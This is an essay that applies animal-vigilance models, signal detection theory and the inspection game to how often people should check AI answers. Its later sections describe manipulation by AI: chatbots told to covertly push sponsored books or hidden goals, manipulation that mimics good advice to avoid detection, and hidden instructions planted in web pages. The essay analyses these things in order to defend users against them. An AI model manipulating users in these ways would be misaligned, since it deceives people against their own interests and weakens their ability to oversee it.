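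### Wariness when nothing looks wrong

The deer described so far watches at a constant rate. A real deer hears twigs snap and catches scents, so it can do most of its watching when a lion is probably near. Brown and colleagues compare deer that differ in how much they know about whether a lion is near.

Suppose a lion is nearby 10% of the time, and m is 1 while it is there and 0 otherwise. With the same values as before, a deer that knows only the 10% figure should watch 25% of the time, whether or not a lion is there. A deer that always knows where the lions are should watch constantly while one is near and never otherwise. It then spends only 10% of its time watching, which leaves more time to eat, and its risk falls from 0.05 to 0.02 per period.

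Most animals are somewhere in between. They keep a baseline level of wariness, which Brown and colleagues write as m′, when they have no sign of a predator. Once a predator arrives, the prey gradually notices the signs, and after time t its estimate of the danger has risen to

m′ + (M − m′) × (1 − e^(−αt))

where M is the true encounter rate with a predator nearby and α is how quickly the prey notices. If α is very high, the baseline can be close to zero, because the prey will react in time. If α is close to zero, the baseline has to be the long-run average danger, since the prey will get no useful warning. The best baseline also rises with the number of predators and falls with the number of other prey.

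A user's baseline wariness is how suspicious they should be of an answer that looks ordinary. This depends on how often the AI is wrong and how easy its errors are to spot. If the AI's wrong figures tend to look wrong, the user can relax until one does. Users need to check answers that look fine more often when the AI's wrong answers read as well as its right ones.

A baseline can be too high or too low. The deer with m = 0.1 should watch 25% of the time. If it believes lions are four times as common as they are, it watches 75% of the time, giving up an extra half a period's feeding to avoid captures that would have caused an average loss equal to only a quarter of a period's feeding. If it believes lions are a quarter as common as they are, it never watches. It gains a quarter of a period's feeding, but the extra captures cause an average loss equal to half a period's feeding. The net loss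 is a quarter of a period's feeding in both cases, so the two mistakes are equally harmful here, unlike in Lijo's model, where a large underestimate of a high error rate does much more damage than an overestimate.

Evolution may give an animal a suitable baseline, but users have to learn theirs. Sherratt and O'Neill studied how people do this in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* (2023). They showed 36 volunteers a series of 50 grey circles, some good and some bad. Good circles tended to be darker, but the volunteers weren't told this. Accepting a good circle earned a point and accepting a bad one lost a point. Rejecting a circle had no effect on the score, and the volunteer never found out whether it was good.

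In the harder version, the two kinds of circle had a d′ of 1. An ideal player who knew all the odds would accept shades up to about 149 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) if 70% of the circles were good, but only up to about 106 if 30% were. The volunteers' choices fitted a learning rule better than a cutoff known from the start. Under that rule, people estimate a circle's expected payoff from the circles they have accepted so far, and their chance of accepting it rises gradually with that estimate.

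Caution can therefore perpetuate itself. Someone who tried an AI two years ago, caught it inventing a citation and has rejected its answers ever since can't notice that it now errs less often. People who accept answers learn more, though more slowly than the volunteers did, because a wrong figure may not come to light for months, if ever. Sherratt and O'Neill's volunteers couldn't check a circle without accepting it, but AI users can usually check an answer before they accept it. Checking can therefore be worthwhile even when an answer is probably right, because it helps users estimate the error rate.

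### Watching in groups

Many animals share the work of watching for predators. If one deer spots a lion and runs, the others run too, so each can spend more time eating. Groups also protect their members through dilution, because a lion that catches one deer out of ten leaves the other nine alone.

Beauchamp, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis of the group-size effect on vigilance in mammals*, combined 296 results from 97 species. Mammals in larger groups tended to watch less, with an average correlation of −0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.66 to −0.22), but 43% of the results were compatible with no effect or with an effect in the opposite direction. There were fewer small studies with weak effects than expected, which suggests that some went unpublished and that the true average is weaker. The effect was smaller in the breeding season, when rivals matter more, so part of the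 variation may arise because animals in groups also watch one another.

*Many-eyes and sentinels in selfish and cooperative groups* (Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues, 2026) models how much each member of a group should watch for predators. An animal with vigilance v has a 1 − e^(−v) chance of spotting an approaching predator. If the animals watch independently, the group's chance is 1 − e^(−S), where S is their total vigilance. This is the exponential law from search theory again, with the effort spread over several searchers.

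Every member of a group benefits when anyone spots the predator, but watching takes effort, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. Suppose that watching at level v takes e^v − 1 units of effort, one of the curves Pilgrim and colleagues use, and that an undetected predator would do each animal 20 units of harm. An animal on its own should then watch enough to spot 78% of predators. In a group of four in which each looks after its own interests, each animal spots only 45%, though together they spot 91%. If the four cooperated for the good of the group, each would spot 58%, and together they would spot 97%. The selfish group watches too little, but its members are still safer than a lone animal and spend less effort.

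Four colleagues who read the same AI-written report are in a similar position to prey animals in a group. Each can reasonably check less than a sole reader would, and each has a reason to check less than would be best for all of them. This depends on their checks being independent and on anyone who finds an error telling the others, conditions that office readers often fail to meet. Readers who rely on the same impression of what sounds right will miss the same errors. The dilution of risk in a group doesn't carry over, because a wrong figure in a shared report can harm everybody who uses it. Many AI answers also have only one reader, who can't rely on others to check.

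Some species use a sentinel instead. One meerkat, for example, stands guard on a mound while the others feed. Pilgrim and colleagues find that the better arrangement depends on how the burden of watching grows as an animal watches more. In an open field, a quick look takes little effort but an animal that watched constantly would starve, so it makes sense for every animal to watch a little. Where an animal first has to climb a mound or a tree, most of the effort comes at the start, so it might as well keep watching once it is up there. It is then more efficient for one animal to do most of the watching. The researchers speculate that the same pattern explains why people have both neighbourhood watches and lifeguards.

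If they are right, a team should share the checking among its members when errors are visible to anyone who reads with care, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. It should give the job to one person when most of the effort goes into preparing to check, such as gaining access to a database or learning an unfamiliar area of law.

### Why frequent false alarms can be worthwhile

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why a watchful animal should often run from rustles in the grass that turn out to be harmless. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that didn't might also miss a real fire. Nesse argues that natural selection has set the body's defences the same way, and that this is why panic, vomiting, coughing and pain often seem excessive.

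In Nesse's example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories. Staying when there is a lion costs the equivalent of 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a lion is greater than

(cost of responding)/(cost of not responding to a real danger)

which is 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is true only of noises right at the threshold. Some noises are much more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower, though it may still be very high.

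In 2000, Haselton and Buss proposed error management theory, which explains biases in human judgement with a related argument. If one kind of mistake has been much more harmful than the other over evolutionary time, we would expect people to lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if this makes them wrong more often.

Nesse's principle applies the signal detection rule for setting a threshold to cases where responding takes little effort and a miss is disastrous. If a check takes 10 minutes and a missed error would waste 600, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 in 60. At that threshold, 59 of every 60 checks find nothing on average. A long run of fruitless checks therefore doesn't show that checking is pointless, because the checks are meant to catch a rare error that would waste far more time.

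Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe. In the earlier example with an error rate of 10%, a user with a d′ of 1 had to flag 92% of right answers to catch 99% of wrong ones. With a d′ of 3, the same threshold would flag only 19% of right answers and still catch 98% of wrong ones.

The principle is weaker when the response gives only partial protection. If a ten-minute check catches only half of the errors, it saves half as much on average, so the chance of an error has to be at least 1 in 30 for the check to be worthwhile. False alarms also add up, which Nesse's rule leaves out because it considers one noise at a time. An animal that runs from every noise will eventually starve. Similarly, ten minutes is little compared with 600, but someone who gets 50 doubtful answers a day would need more than eight hours to check them all.

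### When more danger calls for less caution

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, argue that animals that face the same danger again and again often should not run more readily where predators are more common, contrary to the standard theory. In their model, an animal has to build up ten units of energy before it can breed. At each step it uses one unit, and it gains two if it feeds. It dies if it runs out of energy or feeds while a predator is present. Before each choice it gets an uncertain signal, such as a noise, that tends to be stronger when a predator is there.

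The researchers calculated the best threshold for running at each level of energy, an approach they call state-dependent detection theory. As predators became more common, the threshold went up, so the animal needed a louder noise before it ran. This is because running uses energy, and the animal has to face the same predators for longer to regain it. The animal can run and feed later if predators are rare, but if they are everywhere, it can't keep running and still grow.

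McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, found the same result in a simpler model, in which the animal cannot starve. Let θ be its chance of ever gaining one more unit of energy. At each step it feeds and survives with probability g, or runs with probability h. If it runs, it drops one unit and has to gain two, which it manages with probability θ². Therefore

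θ = g + hθ²

The best threshold for running is the one that maximizes θ. The table uses a signal with a d′ of 2, as McNamara and Trimmer do, and shows how often the animal should run from a harmless noise. For comparison, the third column keeps the payoffs fixed at their values for a 10% chance of a predator, as the standard theory does.

| Chance of a predator at each step | Runs from harmless noises (repeated choices) | Runs from harmless noises (fixed payoffs) | Chance of ever gaining a unit (θ) |
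|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 16% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 27% | 98% |
| 20% | 22% | 42% | 93% |
| 40% | 14% | 61% | 74% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. The usual formula for the threshold still holds, but the losses in it change with the danger. The loss from a needless run, divided by the loss from being killed, is (1 − θ²)/θ², which rises from 0.05 to 0.80 as the chance of a predator goes from 10% to 40%. In a very dangerous place, an animal that runs has a poor chance of recovering what it lost, and an animal that dies gives up a future that wasn't worth much.

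The reversal has limits. When Trimmer and colleagues added a constant risk of death from causes the animal can't control, such as disease, the best strategy became more cautious at first and then bolder as predators went from rare to common. The reversal also depends on the danger lasting, because the animal should hide and wait if the predators will probably leave soon. McNamara and Trimmer state that the standard predictions apply if running doesn't use up the animal's reserves.

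### Danger that comes and goes

The idea that long-lasting danger should make animals less cautious is older than these models. Lima and Bednekoff (1999), in *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior*, called it the risk allocation hypothesis. Suppose an animal needs 12 hours of feeding a day. If predators are around for two hours, it can hide for both and still have enough time to eat. If they are around for 20 hours, it has to feed for at least eight of them, even if it eats throughout the four safe hours. Lima and Bednekoff therefore expect animals to be most cautious when danger is brief and rare, and less cautious as it becomes more frequent or lasts longer.

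The simpler expectation is that more risk leads to more caution. *Risk allocation in a freshwater gastropod* (2025) calls this the threat-sensitivity hypothesis and says it has wide support across different kinds of animal. The two ideas both predict more caution in a dangerous moment than in a safe one, but they differ on what happens when dangerous moments become more common.

Van Buskirk, Müller and colleagues tested this with pool frog tadpoles in *A test of the risk allocation hypothesis* (2002). They moved the tadpoles between outdoor tubs, some of which held caged dragonfly larvae. The researchers fed the larvae other tadpoles so that the water carried chemical signs of danger. Different groups of tadpoles spent 17%, 50% or 83% of their time with a predator.

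The tadpoles clearly noticed the danger, since they were 21% less active in tubs with predators. But those that spent 83% of their time at risk were no bolder than those that spent 17%. In a second comparison, the researchers kept the time at risk at 50% and put either one or four predators in the dangerous tub. With four, the tadpoles hid more there. The hypothesis predicts that they would make up for this by feeding more in the safe tub, but they didn't.

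Van Buskirk and colleagues rejected the hypothesis for these tadpoles. Hiding did reduce their growth: tadpoles that spent the most time at risk weighed 434 milligrams at the end, compared with 568 for tadpoles that never met a predator. But they could apparently still find enough food without taking more risks. The researchers suggest that the hypothesis is more likely to hold for animals that need most of their time to feed, such as some desert rodents and small birds.

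Other tests have had mixed results. *Risk Allocation in Anti-Predator Behavior* (Fernández-Juricic and Rodriguez-Prieto, 2010) reports consistent support from studies of cichlid fish, and from elk that watched less in places where they were more often exposed to wolves. One species of crayfish behaved as predicted, but a close relative did not. The paper notes that an animal may not change its behaviour until danger takes up so much of its time that it runs short of food, and an experiment with only two levels of danger can easily miss that point. *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis* (Beauchamp and Ruxton, 2011) argues that the model applies less widely than biologists first thought, and that many animals may be unable to track how danger changes over time.

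Even when animals do become bolder, they may have habituated, meaning they have learned that a particular sign is harmless. Testing the animals with a new kind of threat can separate habituation from a shortage of feeding time. An animal that has got used to one smell should still react to an unfamiliar predator, while an animal short of feeding time should react less to any threat. Researchers who studied blackbirds in city parks used a radio-controlled vehicle as the new threat and concluded that both explanations applied.

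The same ambiguity arises when office workers stop responding to an AI tool's frequent warnings. They may have learned that the warnings are usually wrong, in which case more accurate warnings would help. Or they may have no time to act on any warning, in which case better warnings would help much less. Lima and Bednekoff also caution that experiments that expose animals to brief danger in an otherwise safe setting probably overestimate how cautious animals are when danger is constant. If people are similar, they may check more often in a half-hour experiment than they would during a full week of work with an unreliable AI.

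### Which case is closer to everyday AI use

Holen and Sherratt (2021) bring the conflicting results together in a review of models of animals choosing prey, searching for mates and deciding whether to help relatives. When the animal maximizes its payoff from a single encounter, more danger makes it less accepting. When it has repeated encounters, more danger can make it either less or more accepting. In the models they reviewed, it becomes more accepting only if the bad outcome is worse than the alternatives but not harmful in itself. A bird that eats a poor insect has mainly wasted time it could have spent on a better one, so it has less reason to be fussy when good insects become scarce. A poisonous insect, however, does the same damage no matter how scarce the good ones are.

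Both cases occur with AI. Suppose a user who doesn't like an answer asks the AI again, each request takes 5 minutes, and the user's d′ is 2. Suppose also that each new answer is independent of the last, which favours asking again, since an AI may well repeat its mistake. If the AI is suggesting slogans and a bad one takes 10 minutes to rewrite, the user should reject about half of the bad ones when 30% are bad. When 50% are bad, the user should accept any slogan, because asking again would take as long, on average, as rewriting a bad one.

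If the answers contain figures, and a wrong one wastes 600 minutes, the user should become more cautious as errors become more common. Under the best policy, the user accepts about 59% of right answers at first sight when the error rate is 10%, and about 44% when it is 30%. Using the same AI repeatedly isn't enough to reverse the standard result when each error does serious harm.

Most everyday checking is even closer to the standard case. A deer that runs from a harmless noise gets less food and has to face more danger to replace it. A user who checks a correct figure loses ten minutes but still has the figure, and doesn't need to rely on more AI answers to make up for it. An error the user misses also takes about the same effort to fix whether the AI makes many errors or few. This matches McNamara and Trimmer's condition for the standard predictions, so users should normally check more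 when the AI errs more.

The main exception is a user with a fixed amount of work and too little time to check it. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1 has to process every answer the AI produces, but has time to check only one in five. This user should check the most suspicious fifth. When the AI errs more often, more answers look suspicious, so an answer has to look worse to be in that fifth. The user misses 44% of the errors when the AI errs 1% of the time, 49% when it errs 10% of the time, and 59% when it errs 30% of the time. The user seems to become more careless as the AI gets worse, but no other choice would catch more errors in the time available.

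## The view that possible manipulation calls for a different rule

Checking does not change how often an AI makes honest mistakes. If it misreads one filing in a hundred, a user who checks every figure receives as many wrong figures as a user who checks none. Manipulation is advice shaped to serve an interest other than the user's, by means the user would object to. How often it happens may depend on whether users check, because whoever shapes the advice may be able to choose when to mislead. A manipulator can give sound advice while users are checking and mislead them once they stop. A manipulator can also copy the signs people use to recognise good advice, so that misleading answers look no more suspicious than sound ones.

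If the error rate of an AI's advice partly depends on how much users check it, a user can't measure the error rate first and then work out how much to check.

### A game between a checker and a deceiver

Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. *A quantum extension to inspection game* (2015) credits the game to Dresher and gives as examples an inspector facing a smuggler and an employer facing a worker who may shirk. With AI advice, a user decides whether to check an answer, and a deceiver, such as a company that runs the AI, decides whether to make it misleading.

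A check lowers the user's payoff by k and catches a deceptive answer with probability s. A deceptive answer that the user doesn't catch lowers the user's payoff by L. The deceiver gains g if the user doesn't catch the deceptive answer, loses P if the user does, and gains nothing from an honest answer. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | The answer is honest | The answer is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
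| The user checks | User: −k. Deceiver: 0 | User: −k − (1 − s)L. Deceiver: (1 − s)g − sP |
| The user doesn't check | User: 0. Deceiver: 0 | User: −L. Deceiver: g |

Suppose that checks take little enough effort to be worthwhile when every answer is deceptive, and are effective enough to make honesty the deceiver's better choice when the user always checks. Then no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the user never checks, the deceiver should always deceive. The user should then check everything, so the deceiver should be honest, and the user should then stop checking. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that because one side always wants to switch, both sides act partly at random in the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone.

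Let x be the share of answers that are deceptive and y the share that the user checks. A check saves the user xsL on average and costs k. The user has no reason to prefer checking or not checking when these are equal, which gives

x* = k/(sL)

A deceptive answer earns the deceiver (1 − ys)g − ysP on average. This is zero, the same as the payoff from honesty, when

y* = g/(s(g + P))

The first row of the table shows the equilibrium when a check takes 10 minutes and catches half of all deceptive answers, a missed deceptive answer wastes 600 minutes, and the deceiver loses four times as much when caught as it gains when it isn't caught. Each later row changes one of these numbers.

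| | Answers that are deceptive | Answers the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 3.3% | 40% |
| A missed deception wastes 1,200 minutes | 1.7% | 40% |
| The deceiver's penalty doubles | 3.3% | 22% |
| A check takes 5 minutes | 1.7% | 40% |
| A check catches 80% of deceptive answers | 2.1% | 25% |

Doubling the user's loss doesn't change how often the user checks. A user with more to lose would check everything if the rate of deception stayed the same, so the deceiver has to deceive less often. A heavier penalty for deception doesn't change how often the deceiver deceives, but it lets the user check less. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the corresponding result for crime, that harsher punishment has no effect on how often people offend, as paradoxical. In Lijo's model, by contrast, higher stakes always call for at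 least as much checking.

The two models share the rate k/(sL), though, which is the break-even error rate for a check of fixed length. The deceiver adds deception until wrong answers are just common enough to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the AI also makes honest errors that do the same harm and are just as easy to catch. If it errs on 5% of answers, the user should check them all anyway, so deception isn't worthwhile. If it errs on 1%, the deceiver can mislead the user in another 2.3% of answers, which brings the total to the break-even rate of 3.3%. Possible manipulation therefore matters most when the AI is otherwise so accurate that, by the ordinary calculation, the user should stop checking.

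In equilibrium the user loses an average of k/s, or 20 minutes, per answer. If the user could commit to checking slightly more than 40% of answers at random, and let the deceiver know it, the deceiver would no longer gain from deceiving, and the user would lose only the time spent checking, about 4 minutes per answer. This commitment is hard to keep, because once every answer is honest, each check looks like a waste of time. An employer can solve this by auditing a fixed share of answers whatever the audits find.

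All of this depends on checks that work. If a check catches fewer than 20% of deceptive answers, deception is still advantageous even when the user checks every answer. The cost of checking also matters. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) studies a seller who may deliver a worse AI model than promised to a buyer who can test it, and finds that more expensive tests may encourage the seller to cheat.

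### Bad advice that looks good

Animals have long imitated trustworthy signals. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes edible moths that make the warning clicks of poisonous ones, and spiders that attract male moths with the scent of a female. When a mimic matches its model closely, a predator may be unable to tell them apart even if it looks for longer. Experience can also make an animal easier to fool. Ghost mantises, which look like dead leaves, caught more crickets when the crickets had already met real dead leaves and found them harmless. Similarly, a long run of good answers from an AI may make a person easier to fool.

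When misleading answers imitate sound ones, a user who judges answers by how they look is less able to tell them apart, so sensitivity (d′) falls. If the two look exactly alike, d′ is zero, and the user will find no more deception by checking the most suspicious answers than by checking the same number at random. If misleading answers look better than sound ones, the user will find less deception this way than by checking at random. A user who fears manipulation should therefore choose some answers to check at random, or choose those where somebody has something to gain, such as a recommendation to buy.

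Signs of good advice can also mislead even when the AI isn't trying to imitate them. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that a fluent explanation from a person is evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to speak fluently about a subject one doesn't understand. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Its warmth and patience take no effort, and it seems to have nothing to sell, although the company that runs it may have a commercial interest. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals", because the AI has them but they don't indicate what they would in a person. This is a hypothesis about why people might be less careful with AI advice, and Maynard acknowledges that they may learn to discount such features, as they learned to discount advertising.

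### How people judge an adviser's motives

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people already have a set of mental abilities, called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They reason that listeners want true information, while speakers want to produce some effect and may do so better with a falsehood. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them so often that listening would no longer be worthwhile.

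Sperber and colleagues contrast vigilance with blind trust, and say that vigilance makes ordinary trust possible. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also keep track of where they are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

Some psychologists believe that people accept what they hear by default and question it only afterwards. In one well-known experiment, participants read statements about the meanings of Hopi words and then learned whether each was true or false. Those who were distracted while learning this tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about Hopi vocabulary. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

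A reliable adviser has to be both competent and benevolent, meaning willing to share what they know honestly. An adviser can have one quality without the other, and both vary with the situation. Sperber and colleagues suggest that you might trust Joan's opinion of Japanese prints, but trust it less when she is selling one. Motives matter more because people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. Even trained people find it hard to tell when three-year-olds are lying.

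The short paper *Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") applies the idea to AI. It argues that people can reasonably stop questioning an AI system as long as they are ready to start again when they see signs that it is unreliable. On this view, vigilance doesn't include actively searching for such signs, because searching would be incompatible with trust. That may be enough to catch honest errors that tend to look wrong, but a manipulator who imitates good advice gives no such signs.

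Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how an ideal listener would take an adviser's motives into account. In their model, the adviser values an action at

λ × (reward to the listener) + (1 − λ) × (reward to the adviser)

where λ is the adviser's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The adviser tends to recommend whatever has the highest value on this scale, though not every time. The listener hears the recommendation and uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to how good the action is likely to be.

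This simplified example uses invented numbers. A credit card is equally likely to be better or worse for you than the alternative, and somebody recommends it. The table shows how likely the card is to be better, given the recommendation.

| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | No referral bonus | Large referral bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% |

When an adviser gets no bonus for recommending a card, the most likely reason for the recommendation is that the card is good. A bonus provides another possible reason, so the recommendation becomes weaker evidence about the card. The bonus makes little difference if the adviser is very benevolent, because they would hardly ever recommend a bad card for money. It also makes only a modest difference if the adviser is very selfish, because their advice was worth little even without the bonus.

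Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 American adults, who read about recommendations for credit cards, houses and medicines. In the credit card story, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated how good the card was likely to be for them. As the model predicted, larger bonuses made people more sceptical, but less so when they thought the adviser cared about them. Across the 16 combinations in each story, the average ratings correlated with the model's predictions, with coefficients between 0.94 and 0.99.

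A much simpler rule did about as well as the full model in the first experiment. That rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's benevolence, explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, against 31.7% for the full model. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 555 people, in which adviser and listener gained together. For example, the two split the referral bonus, or drug companies paid doctors according to how well their earlier patients had done. The simple rule predicts that people will still distrust an adviser with a large incentive, while the full model predicts that they will trust such an adviser more, which they did. The full model's correlation with average ratings was 0.96 in each story, while the simple rule's ranged from −0.21 to −0.59.

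The experiments show that people can reason sensibly about an adviser's motives when they know them. The researchers told participants what the adviser stood to gain, and in the second experiment they explained how the rewards were linked and excluded people who still misunderstood. Somebody who asks a chatbot which credit card to get usually doesn't know whether anyone earns a bonus for the recommendation. The advisers in the experiments were also imaginary humans rather than chatbots.

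### Checking less as a relationship goes on

The inspection game treats each answer as a separate encounter, but people often use the same AI for months and can take its record into account. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled a user who checks an AI closely at first and less often once it has behaved well for a while. They call this reduced checking "trust", meaning a behaviour rather than a belief.

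In their model, two players meet about 50 times and each time choose whether to cooperate or defect. A sales chatbot cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing expensive ones. The customer cooperates by continuing to use it. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If both defect, neither gains anything. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. A player can learn what the other did only by checking, which reduces the checking player's payoff by 0.25.

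A player using the strategy tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, and so pays the monitoring cost in every round. A "truster" plays tit-for-tat until the other player's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. After that, the truster cooperates and checks only one round in four, at random. If a check reveals a defection, the truster goes back to tit-for-tat for good. An "exploiter" cooperates until the truster relaxes and then defects every time.

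Two tit-for-tat players earn 37.5 each over 50 rounds, while two trusters earn about 46 each because they lose less of their payoff to monitoring. An exploiter who meets a truster cheats for about four rounds before being caught and earns only about 10. But if the truster checks one round in a hundred, the exploiter earns about 78, compared with about 49 for a partner who stays honest. Short relationships are also risky, because over ten rounds cheating earns slightly more than honesty even against a truster who checks one round in four.

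Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Trusters were the most common type while the monitoring cost was below about 0.3. When the cost was high, players who always defect took over. Trusters did best at moderate stakes. When the stakes were very high and relationships lasted only about 20 rounds, exploiters took over, but longer relationships let trusters succeed at higher stakes. When the monitoring cost was low and trusters rarely monitored, their presence reduced cooperation.

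*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to players who sometimes defect by mistake. Trusters remained common, but they increased cooperation mainly in games with a strong temptation to cheat. Mistakes made trust more useful, up to a point. A tit-for-tat player retaliates against every accidental defection, while a truster misses most of them and keeps cooperating. In the original game, trusters increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2–3% of rounds.

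These models support a rule of checking everything at first, then occasionally and unpredictably, and never stopping completely. They don't specify exactly how often a user should check. The researchers chose the truster's threshold and checking rate themselves, and they assumed that every check reveals the truth. They also assumed that lost trust never returns and that an exploiter knows exactly when the truster relaxes, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case for trusters.

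### How well people notice manipulation by AI

In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*). They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

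| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion and no labels | 40.7% | 9.5% |

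Most participants failed because they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but those who did named books that were sponsored about 80% of the time. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also less effective. Compared with the neutral chatbot, hidden persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by about 14 percentage points, while open persuasion raised it by 34.

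The warning and labels had surprisingly little effect, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Participants in Oktar and colleagues' first experiment discounted advice sharply when they learned of a bonus, but they were rating a one-line recommendation from an imaginary person. It may be harder to be as cautious in the middle of a helpful conversation.

The chatbots rarely lied outright. They praised the sponsored books and described the others flatly, with added warnings. A user who checked each statement against a source would find little to correct, so the checks that catch honest errors may have a low chance, s, of catching this kind of manipulation. To catch it, the user would have to look into the options the AI played down.

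It isn't clear how much harm the persuasion did. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, only about 5% of them, on net, changed their minds. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so the experiment measured how well people notice manipulation unaided. It provides little evidence of how much a proper check would catch.

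Google DeepMind tested its own Gemini 3 Pro on more serious subjects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments on public policy, investments and food supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

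An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model had been instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had been given only the goal. These figures don't measure how often the tactics appear in ordinary use, because the researchers gave the model a hidden goal in both cases.

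Using more of these tactics didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards, and the two versions didn't differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial of 233 people. AI agents with hidden aims moved participants towards harmful options, and giving the agents a set of established manipulation strategies didn't make the harm worse. A user who watches for pushy or emotional language may therefore miss much of the danger, which comes from the hidden aim.

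People may also miss manipulation because it resembles good manners. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), many participants expected flattery and easy agreement from a chatbot and saw nothing wrong with them, although some grew suspicious when the praise became excessive. Users who got the information they wanted often didn't notice or mind the persuasion that came with it.

Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them, or one in 1,300, would have a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Actual distortion was rarer. The estimate isn't a rate of manipulation, because an AI can reinforce a false belief by being too agreeable, without serving anyone else's interest.

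### Sponsors, models and third parties

Manipulation can come from the company that runs the AI or a sponsor that pays that company, from the model itself, or from an outsider. The inspection game gives different results for each, because each has different things to gain and lose.

A company or sponsor fits the game best because it earns money from the sales it steers and can lose customers or face fines if people find out. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google brought advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and these reportedly reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within six weeks. This revenue gives companies a reason to let sponsors influence the answer itself, although an advert clearly separated from the answer isn't manipulation. The book experiment and the Gemini experiments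 tested this kind of case, in which somebody else gives the model its goal.

A model might also manipulate people to pursue a goal that its developer never intended. None of these experiments measures how often that happens. The developer could retrain or withdraw such a model, but it is unclear whether this would deter it, because the model would have to foresee the consequence and have goals that gave it a reason to avoid it.

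A third party might plant false reviews or hidden instructions in web pages that the AI reads. If nobody can trace the culprit, the penalty P is zero. The formula for the checking rate then becomes 1/s, which is at least 100%, so checking cannot deter the outsider if it misses any deception. Checks can still catch the bad advice, but users should decide how much to check as they would for honest error, based on how common and how harmful it is. Akbulut and colleagues excluded the use of AI as a tool in other people's influence campaigns, so their figures don't show how common this kind of manipulation is.

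### The objection that an AI doesn't respond to being checked

The inspection game assumes a deceiver who adjusts to how often users check, but a language model may not adjust. A chatbot usually can't detect whether someone compares its answer with a source after closing the window. If it favours a sponsor's products in 3% of answers, it may do so whether or not users check. The slant is then part of the error rate, q, and the ordinary calculation applies. A user whose break-even rate is 5% should not check at all, and random checks would not reduce the slant.

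Han and colleagues model the AI as a player because it acts for its designer, whose goals may conflict with the user's. The designer can respond to users even if the AI can't. A company can see complaints, cancellations and sales, and change the system accordingly. It doesn't need to intend deception. If it tries several versions of a chatbot and keeps whichever earns the most, a version that misleads people will survive as long as few of them notice. Similarly, successful strategies in the evolutionary models spread by imitation, without anyone having to work out the equilibrium.

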